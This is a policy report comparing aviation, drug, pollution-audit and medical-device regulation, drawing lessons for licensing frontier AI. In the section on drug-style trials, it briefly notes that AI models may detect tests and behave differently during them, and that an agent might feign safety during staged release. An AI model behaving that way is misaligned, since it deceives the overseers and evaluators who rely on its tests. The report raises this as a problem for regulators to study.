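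The FAA had also taken back the final check of each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. A production fault still led to an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The aircraft was about two months old, so the FAA itself had issued its airworthiness certificate. A final inspection can easily miss a fault hidden behind a cabin wall, whoever does it. After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

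The FAA began returning the final checks to Boeing in September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that its findings and Boeing's were comparable, and it let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test delegation, because both sides checked similar aircraft from the same factories. But the announcement contains no figures. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they may be less careful now that the comparison is over. The result also applies only to how well Boeing builds its aircraft. The faults in MCAS were part of the approved design, so a perfectly built MAX would still have had them.

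The FAA did more of the certification work itself for the MAX-7, a newer version of the aircraft. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments, and required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX-7 on 3 August, after almost a decade of review. Some of that time was spent fixing problems, including one that could have made the engine inlet overheat, so not all of it was regulatory delay.

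### Aviation's wider safety record

Defenders of delegation can point out that the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and that flying became much safer in that time. In August 2018, two months before the first MAX crash, the FAA reported that US commercial aviation deaths per passenger had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. If manufacturers' employees had routinely approved dangerous designs, more of those designs would probably have caused accidents over so many flights.

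This record is good evidence that delegation can work, but it makes the system look better than it is. It excludes the MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though the FAA had certified the design. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control could all have reduced deaths even if certification had got worse.

Nobody has run the same industry without delegation for comparison. If the FAA had done all the checking itself, it might have caught the flaws in MCAS, but the same staff would have had less time for every other aircraft. The faults in delegation may also be worse at Boeing than at other manufacturers, whose delegated units the House investigation did not examine.

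## Drug trials and the US Food and Drug Administration

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. The company first tests the drug on growing numbers of people, in stages that resemble the staged release of AI systems. Congress has changed the FDA's powers and deadlines several times, so researchers have been able to compare what happened before and after each change. Several proposals would have the government license frontier AI models in a similar way.

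### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Testing starts in the laboratory and on animals. For every drug the FDA approves, some 5,000 to 10,000 compounds fail, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *From Lab Bench to Bedside* (2014). Before testing a drug on people, the company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The company can start the trial unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold" within 30 days, which is rare.

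Three phases of human trials follow, as FDA's *Step 3* describes.

| Phase | People exposed | Usual length | What it tests | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Which doses people tolerate, and short-term side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Side effects and early signs that the drug works | About 33% |
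| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a particular group of patients, and less common side effects | 25% to 30% |

Multiplied together, these shares imply that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach the market.

The drug company decides when to move from one trial phase to the next, and the FDA doesn't formally approve the move. The company must tell the agency about new trial plans and serious side effects. It can ignore the FDA's suggestions on trial design as long as its trials meet federal standards, but the FDA can stop a trial that puts people at unreasonable risk.

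To sell the drug, the company needs explicit permission, normally based on two large controlled trials. If the FDA doesn't answer, the drug stays off the market, whereas a first trial can go ahead. This difference makes sense because a drug on sale may reach millions of people, while a first trial exposes at most about a hundred. Those people have agreed to take part and doctors watch them closely, so the harm is limited if a busy reviewer misses something.

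Before 1962 the FDA had much less control over both the testing and the sale of drugs. Companies could test drugs on people without the agency's approval and with almost no supervision, and a drug could go on sale unless the agency rejected it within 60 days. The sedative thalidomide exposed the danger of unsupervised testing. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the US market because its maker had not tested it properly, which spared Americans most of the birth defects it caused elsewhere. But doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets as an experimental drug. Seidman (1977) reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 Americans took them, and that women who had received the drug from American sources gave birth to ten babies with deformities.

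In 1962 Congress required companies to submit their plans before testing a drug on people, to get the patients' consent, and to prove in controlled trials that the drug works. The paperwork grew. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of 3,000 patients will have it. The FDA therefore often tells companies to keep studying a drug after approval, but it has less leverage by then. Companies had agreed to 85 such studies for new drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26, according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell (2024) in *An FDA for AI?*

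### The cost of waiting

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law cost American consumers about four times as much as it saved them. They saved roughly $100 million a year by no longer buying drugs that didn't work. But they lost $300 million to $400 million because companies introduced fewer new drugs and gave doctors less information about them, and another $50 million from reduced competition.

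Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing useless new drugs before 1962, they would have found out and demand would have fallen. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

This argument depends on doctors learning from experience. Seidman points out that a doctor neither pays for the drugs nor takes them, and can't learn much about them without large controlled experiments. Steady demand might mean that the drugs worked, or that doctors didn't notice when they failed. Senator Gaylord Nelson made a similar objection at hearings in 1973, citing a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they rarely should.

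The FDA also replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline. He answered that the FDA's idea of an important drug was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a significant change. The FDA refused to put a dollar value on a life and measured neither the benefits nor the costs of regulation, but it asserted that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

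The pharmacologist William Wardell avoided some of these problems by comparing individual drugs. He listed those introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that the US lagged well behind. British doctors considered many of the drugs missing from the US important, while most American doctors hadn't heard of them. Wardell concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects.

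Practolol, one of the British drugs in this debate, suited some heart patients with asthma better than the American alternative. It later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. A comparison that ended in 1971 would have missed this harm and counted the drug's absence from the US only as a loss to Americans. This one case doesn't overturn Wardell's conclusion, but it shows that studies of delay need to follow drugs for many years.

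Some of the American delay had little to do with the law. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman that one very sceptical official had been able to block them. The agency began removing such bottlenecks in 1970. In 1974 Wardell told Congress that the agency had improved markedly, though the legal standard for approval had not changed.

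More recent evidence also suggests that delay can be very harmful. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's approach to later decisions, estimates that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. That case was extreme because the whole country was waiting for the vaccines. For most drugs, Carpenter and Ezell note, the main cost of regulation comes from the trials that the FDA requires, so faster paperwork can remove only part of the wait.

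### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the agency agreed to decide on most applications within six months if the drug promised a major improvement and within 12 months otherwise. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The new staff probably account for some of the drop.

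Unlike the 60-day limit of 1938, these deadlines don't allow a drug to go on sale if the FDA misses them. But the agency risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it misses too many.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn investigated in 2008 whether the FDA's review deadlines had made drugs less safe. They examined how the pattern of approval times changed once deadlines began, using new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have safety problems later. FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli, disputed the study in print the same year.

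Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. Approval in the last two months before a deadline raised the odds that a drug would later need a black-box warning, the strongest kind on a US label, 3.3-fold. It raised the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons 6.9-fold, though withdrawals are rare, so this estimate is based on few drugs.

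The difficulty of the drugs, rather than the deadline, might explain the effect. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and spend all the available time on difficult ones, which would have caused more trouble anyway. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also got similar results when they compared the drugs with ones the FDA approved at the same point in a review before it had deadlines. This makes it less likely that difficult drugs explain the whole effect.

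A separate study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a smaller effect. Among 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of others, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than average, so speed alone doesn't seem to be dangerous, and the FDA probably does approve the easy cases first.

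Informal deadlines provide better evidence that rushing does harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. These drugs later had more serious side effects, including more deaths. It seems unlikely that dangerous drugs would happen to reach the end of their review just before a holiday. The pattern also suggests that officials would still rush some decisions if Congress abolished the formal deadlines.

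The harm may come from the last few weeks of a review, when officials and the company agree on the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, the FDA could start that work earlier and keep the deadline. A drug given a black-box warning stays on sale and doctors learn to use it more carefully, so the warning doesn't mean that the approval was wrong. Faster reviews may have helped more patients than the rushed ones hurt, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines could still be worthwhile.

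### Fees, jobs and reputation

Critics of the 1992 law warned that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates. A company seeking US approval can't apply to a rival agency, so the FDA doesn't have to please any single applicant to keep its income. But the fees come with conditions on speed, and approvals cluster before deadlines, which suggests that the conditions change how the agency works.

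FDA officials can also go on to work for the industry. Scott Gottlieb left as commissioner in April 2019 and joined the board of the drug company Pfizer two months later. The prospect of such jobs gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with companies. But these moves don't show that anyone approved a bad drug in the hope of a job, and employers might prefer a reviewer known for careful work to a lenient one.

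In the 1970s the FDA also faced strong pressure not to approve drugs. Alexander Schmidt, then the commissioner, complained that congressional hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count, while the agency couldn't find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug. Drug companies shared this complaint, so even if they had captured the FDA, they had gained little from it.

Carpenter's own explanation is that the FDA protects its reputation for expertise and reliability among doctors, patients and politicians. It is therefore cautious about drugs that could cause a scandal and faster when organised patients are demanding a treatment. It may also approve an experienced company's drug sooner because it knows and trusts the company's work. This can look like regulatory capture to outsiders even if nobody has improperly influenced the decision.

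Reputation also helps explain the rush before deadlines. Everyone can see immediately when the FDA misses a deadline, but in Downing's study the typical drug with a safety problem had been on sale for 4.2 years before the first problem emerged, and by then the officials who approved it may have moved on. An agency that guards its reputation will therefore work hardest to avoid the errors people notice soonest, which aren't always the ones that harm patients most.

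### How strict approval should be

The usual standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what this figure should be to minimize overall harm to patients.

They imagined a trial with two equal groups, one taking the new drug and the other a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either helps by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and both are equally likely beforehand. A false approval harms each patient by 0.07 on a scale where death is 1, an estimate based on the harm that medical treatment does in general. The harm from a false hold depends on how bad the disease is:

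severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

The years count for more if the disability is worse. The calculation also includes harm during the trial, because some patients take a useless drug and everyone else has to wait for the result.

Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one. In the best trial, each group has 1,027 patients and a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of being approved. The table compares this with the usual standard in a trial of the same size.

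| Standard | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a drug that works | Expected harm per patient from wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.5% | 19% | 0.069 |
| Calculated best | 27.9% | 1.2% | 0.014 |

The last figure in the first row is half of 0.025 × 0.07 plus half of 0.19 × 0.71. Almost all of it comes from rejecting drugs that work, and it is nearly five times the figure under the more lenient standard.

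Prostate cancer has a severity of only 0.05, partly because good treatments exist. The best false-positive rate for its trials is 1.2%, so the FDA's usual standard is too lenient for that disease. The published version of the study, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that half of the candidate drugs work. Under that assumption, about 22% of the drugs approved for pancreatic cancer would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked and the FDA kept the same lenient standard, about 72% of approved drugs would be useless. Patients would pay for these useless drugs and might take them instead of something better. Companies might also bring weaker drugs to trial if trials were easier to pass.

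A regulator should accept more risk when people have no good alternative and less when they do. The FDA has faster routes to approval for drugs that treat serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published rules that these routes use a different statistical threshold. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), which covers statistical methods that can take prior evidence into account, still starts from the usual error rate.

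This is a reason not to hold every AI release to the same standard. People who can't have a new chatbot yet can usually keep using the previous one, so wrongly delaying it does them little harm. Wrongly delaying a driverless car that crashes far less often than human drivers does more. But the calculation includes only harm to patients with the disease, whereas an AI model with dangerous hacking skills can hurt people who never use it. Nobody has a figure for that harm comparable to the 0.07 for drugs.

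### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The idea of licensing AI like drugs became prominent in 2023, when the researcher Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like system to Congress. That year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement of the standards, possibly through licences. They worried that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread easily.

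*Certified Safe* proposes that developers of the largest AI projects get approval at two main points, before a large training run and again before deployment. The first approval has no exact equivalent in drug regulation, because a company can invent a molecule without asking the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell explain that AI might need one because a thief can copy and use a model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers hardly anyone.

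After the government's holds on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the think tank Third Way made a new case for compulsory review in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), arguing that the US already vets medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for the most powerful models. Under this proposal, either CAISI or licensed private auditors would review the models. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first, and any decision to block one would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

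Sexton writes that the goal is not to give the government a standing veto, but also says a model that fails its review should not go on sale. If the government runs the review, this rule would give it a veto. The main difference from the June holds would be that officials had to follow known rules, which would be a considerable improvement.

In favour of these proposals, Carpenter and Ezell point out that tests and a veto strengthen each other. A company that needs approval has a reason to run good tests, and the regulator can require it to run them in a particular way. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to keep the FDA's trust for the next application. AI developers depend on new models at least as much as drug companies depend on new drugs. Still, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for such a system exist yet, mainly because regulators lack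 well-defined AI risks that they can measure in large samples, and because the rules would be hard to enforce.

### Whether AI can have drug-style trials

A drug trial has an endpoint, an outcome that the researchers agree on in advance, such as survival after five years. Sometimes they use a substitute that they can measure sooner, such as the size of a tumour. A test of a model's hacking or biology skills is also a kind of substitute, since people care about whether the released model leads to attacks. Nobody has been able to check how well the test scores predict that. Regulators know from long experience that drugs can damage the liver and how to measure the damage, but they have no similar list of known harms for frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that banks passed before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a large enough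 fall in house prices.

Another difference is that one patient's bad reaction to a drug doesn't usually cause another's, so a trial of 3,000 people is good evidence of how the next 3,000 will respond. But if one user finds a way around a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the next day. A trial with 3,000 well-behaved users could easily miss such a workaround.

A drug is also a much more stable product than an AI model. Every pill contains the same molecule, so doctors can pool what they learn from thousands of patients. AI models change so often that a regulator would constantly have to decide when a change needs a new review, a question also raised by Boeing's redesign of MCAS. It is also unclear which models a licence should cover. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that "frontier AI" has no agreed definition, and *Governing AI Beyond the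 Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that laws based on the scale of a model's initial training may miss systems that improve in other ways.

Trials predict how a drug will behave in use partly because a drug's chemistry doesn't change when it is being tested. AI models often detect tests and could behave differently during them. Releasing a model to a few partners first gives more realistic evidence, but an agent aiming to seem safe could behave well during that stage too.

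FDA-style approval would also be too slow for many AI models, because developers replace them every few months and even the FDA's faster deadline is six months. Sexton acknowledges that the FDA can take years to act, citing a sunscreen ingredient that it approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) asserts that an AI approval scheme "would necessarily have the flexibility and agility" that earlier ones lack. The FDA's history gives little support for this, because the agency became faster only after it got deadlines and money for more staff. Its drug centre employed 2,395 people in 2005. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, and Sexton wants at least $100 million.

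A short deadline would help developers plan, but officials would probably rush some decisions to meet it, as they do at the FDA. The June 2026 order allows 30 days, as the FDA has before a first human trial, but unlike the FDA, it has no clear rule for what happens if that time passes without a decision. Letting a release proceed by default would be reasonable if it went to a small group of partners and the developer could withdraw the model, but reckless if the developer were publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

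Drug-style trials would suit decisions about supervision much better. Suppose Mender's developer wants to let it repair software without a customer's approval. The developer could keep the model fixed, turn approvals off for a random half of the customers willing to take part, and count the changes that broke something in each group. If failures rose from one to two per 1,000 changes, a trial with about 23,500 changes in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The trial would need more changes if failures clustered at a few customers. Even so, an agent might produce that many in days, while a drug trial of that size would take years.

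A regulator could require such a trial and approve the next stage based on the result, much as the FDA does. But it couldn't ethically run one to find out whether a model helps people build biological weapons, so officials would have to rely on laboratory tests and their own judgement of how much those tests prove.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learning from them. Drug regulation developed this way. In 1906 the US federal government could only remove bad drugs from sale, and it didn't require proof that a drug works until 1962. European drug regulators were long more lenient than the FDA but later moved towards its standards, so lax countries don't necessarily weaken the rules in strict ones. But Congress tightened the American rules after disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI accidents might be hard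 to recover from.

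## Certifiers paid by those they certify: medical devices in Europe and pollution audits in India

A company that hires its own certifier can replace it, so the certifier has a reason to be lenient. A randomised experiment in India measured how much this incentive affects pollution audits. In Europe, manufacturers choose and pay the private certifiers that approve risky medical devices, while in the United States the FDA approves them.

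### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an outside audit every year. The factory hires and pays a certified audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The system had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

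But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

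- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

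The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, whose auditors had not been told this might happen.

The ordinary audits were very unreliable. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

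The four changes reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more honestly about plants in the new scheme, where their incentives were different. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to lead to a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

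### What the experiment can't separate

Plants got the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But all the auditors in the scheme got it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. A central fund would achieve little if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. Anthropic would prefer to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund, but if developers kept choosing their evaluators, the evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

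Re-checks would also be harder for AI. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but tests for the risk of losing control of AI are still too unsettled to give such consistent results. A regulator could more easily re-check narrower claims, such as how often a model's safeguards block a known attack.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

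### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, manufacturers pay the notified bodies that certify their medical devices, much as industrial plants in Gujarat pay their ordinary auditors. For the riskiest devices, notified bodies check the design and the manufacturer's quality system before sale, then visit the factory from time to time.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certificate for its breast implants but secretly filled many of them with industrial rather than medical-grade silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). French health inspectors, not the certifier, uncovered the fraud.

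PIP's certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using medical-grade silicone.

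In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or look at business records. It had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier that doesn't look at records or products is unlikely to find such evidence.

The court held that certifiers are there to protect patients. But *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from them. French and German courts disagreed. A commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts had rejected such claims, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's highest civil court later rejected Schmitt's claim too. In France,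 TÜV Rheinland won an appeal in 2015, but a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

The PIP case is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment against letting companies pay their own certifiers. In Gujarat, the auditors themselves invented readings. PIP deceived its certifier, and the law required little checking, so a certifier paid by the state might also have missed the fraud. Still, a certifier that depends on its clients has little reason to do more than the law requires, because surprise visits cost money and may drive clients to a competitor.

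### Stricter rules and too few certifiers

The PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, certifiers must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The regulation also requires manufacturers of high-risk devices to collect more clinical data before and after sale, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

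The regulation also required certifiers to qualify again, and too few had done so in time. Manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of devices already on the market, and getting one commonly took more than a year. The EU had planned to apply the regulation from May 2020 but delayed it by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 it also extended the May 2024 deadline for existing devices, partly because the certifiers couldn't handle the work. The riskiest devices got until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028, provided the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate.

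The extension reduced the risk that hospitals would lose useful devices just because their certificates had expired. But it left devices on sale for years under rules the EU had already judged too weak. The EU should have made sure enough certifiers were ready before setting the deadlines. It could face the same choice over AI systems that need outside assessment under the AI Act.

### The same devices in Europe and the United States

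Researchers have been able to compare the FDA's decisions with those of Europe's certifiers because both have often judged the same devices. Thomas Hwang and colleagues studied 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that European certifiers approved between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also approved 206 of them, and 63% of those reached Europe first, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*.

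Devices approved first in Europe were nearly three times as likely to have a safety alert or recall as those approved first in the United States, according to JBJS (2016), an orthopaedic surgery journal. But manufacturers decide where to launch, so they may have taken their less proven devices to Europe. This would make the European certifiers look worse at judging any given device than they were, though they did approve the devices that later had problems. Doctors also had little evidence to work with, because fewer than half of the devices that Hwang's team considered major innovations had published trial results.

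A count of recalls leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a device sooner. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh that benefit against the risks for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. They used monthly data from American and European hospitals for 2004 to 2013. During that time the FDA required proof that a stent was safe and effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. European certifiers assessed safety but didn't require the same proof of effectiveness.

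| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both markets | 10 months earlier | 10 months later |
| Stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in Europe | 85% of those the FDA approved |
| Average number of patients in published trials | 280 | 1,313 |

Grennan and Town estimated how good doctors thought each stent was, and how uncertain they were about it, from the hospitals' choices and the prices they paid. While a stent already on sale in Europe was going through an American trial, European doctors used it more and their use became steadier. Stents without an American trial showed neither trend. This suggests that doctors learned a lot from the trials and almost nothing from everyday use. Nobody was systematically recording which stent each European patient received and how the patient fared.

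In their economic model, the total benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials before sale lasted at least 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. Longer trials would have raised the benefit in Europe by up to 3% to 7%, after counting the delay. The American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model.

Europe also benefited from trials that the FDA required. If the United States had tested stents as little as Europe did, European patients and manufacturers would have been 6.4% worse off. Light rules can therefore look more successful than they are when stricter rules elsewhere make companies produce the evidence.

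Better records after sale could have reduced the need for long trials. In the extreme case where doctors learned as much from everyday use as from trials, at no extra cost, the gain could have been 15% to 18%, because stents could have gone on sale sooner. The best trial length was longer when existing stents were good, because patients then lost less by waiting, and shorter when trials were expensive.

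The stent study is much more informative about how much evidence to require than about who should judge it. Europe had both private certifiers and an easier standard, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A private certifier could insist on a long trial if the law required one. Writing for LSE, Grennan and Town called Europe's stricter clinical requirements a step in the right direction, but urged care in applying their results to other products. Stents may be an unusually favourable case for trials because heart specialists follow the evidence closely.

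### When the FDA relaxed its own rules

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Manufacturers generally need approval based on clinical evidence for a Class III device, the riskiest kind. For a Class II device, they usually have to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For Class I, they generally only register their factories. In an industry survey, companies put the average cost of bringing a device through the FDA's process at $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

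Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the agency moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move.

| Result | Class III to II, such as soft contact lenses | Class II to I, such as ventilator tubing |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Patents and new devices more than doubled | Patents rose by 62%, but the rise was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
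| Price of outpatient procedures that use the device | No clear change | Fell by 32% |
| Reported harm | No significant change overall, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% |

Reported harm fell clearly when devices moved to Class I, where regulation is lighter. Rogers attributes this mainly to legal liability. In the 1990s, a manufacturer sued by an injured patient could often argue in its defence that the FDA had cleared its Class II device. Moving to Class I removed this defence, which gave the manufacturer a stronger reason to prevent injuries.

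Two other results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more to lose in court, while a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying full damages. Safety did not improve when the FDA relaxed its rules for another group of devices in 2015. Their manufacturers had already lost the legal defence, so the change gave them no new reason to be careful.

Older device types did better after the FDA relaxed the rules, probably because engineers already knew how they tended to fail. Rogers estimates that the risk of more serious harm disappears once a device type is about 30 years old for a move from Class III to II, and 63 years old for a move from Class II to I. These ages come from straight lines fitted to very different devices, so they are only a rough guide. The FDA also chose types with relatively low risk, so the results might not hold for others.

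Frontier AI models fit these conditions badly. They are new, researchers are still discovering how they fail, and a catastrophe could cost more than even a large developer could pay. But Rogers's findings raise a problem for the proposal to protect certified AI developers from some lawsuits. A certificate that reduces a developer's liability may also make the developer less careful, and the certifier would have to be good enough to make up for that. Rogers suggests making small device companies carry liability insurance, because insurers would then have a reason to check their safety. AI developers could face a similar requirement, though insurers might struggle to price risks that nobody has measured.

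### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a medical device. AI developers often want to retrain and improve their software, so the FDA has introduced "predetermined change control plans". The manufacturer submits a plan of future changes with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another review.

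FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates guidance from December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and of how the company will limit the risks.

The plan should cover a limited number of specific changes, so it can't be a general permission to improve the product (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). Its methods section covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how users receive the update. The company still needs a new submission if it wants to make a change outside the plan or can't follow the agreed methods (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan also can't give the software a new medical purpose, such as looking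 for cancer instead of lung disease.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the first version's method if that information is missing.

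The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of those with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one. It correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The plan required only that the new version meet the minimum scores set for the original and that the company show neither rate had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

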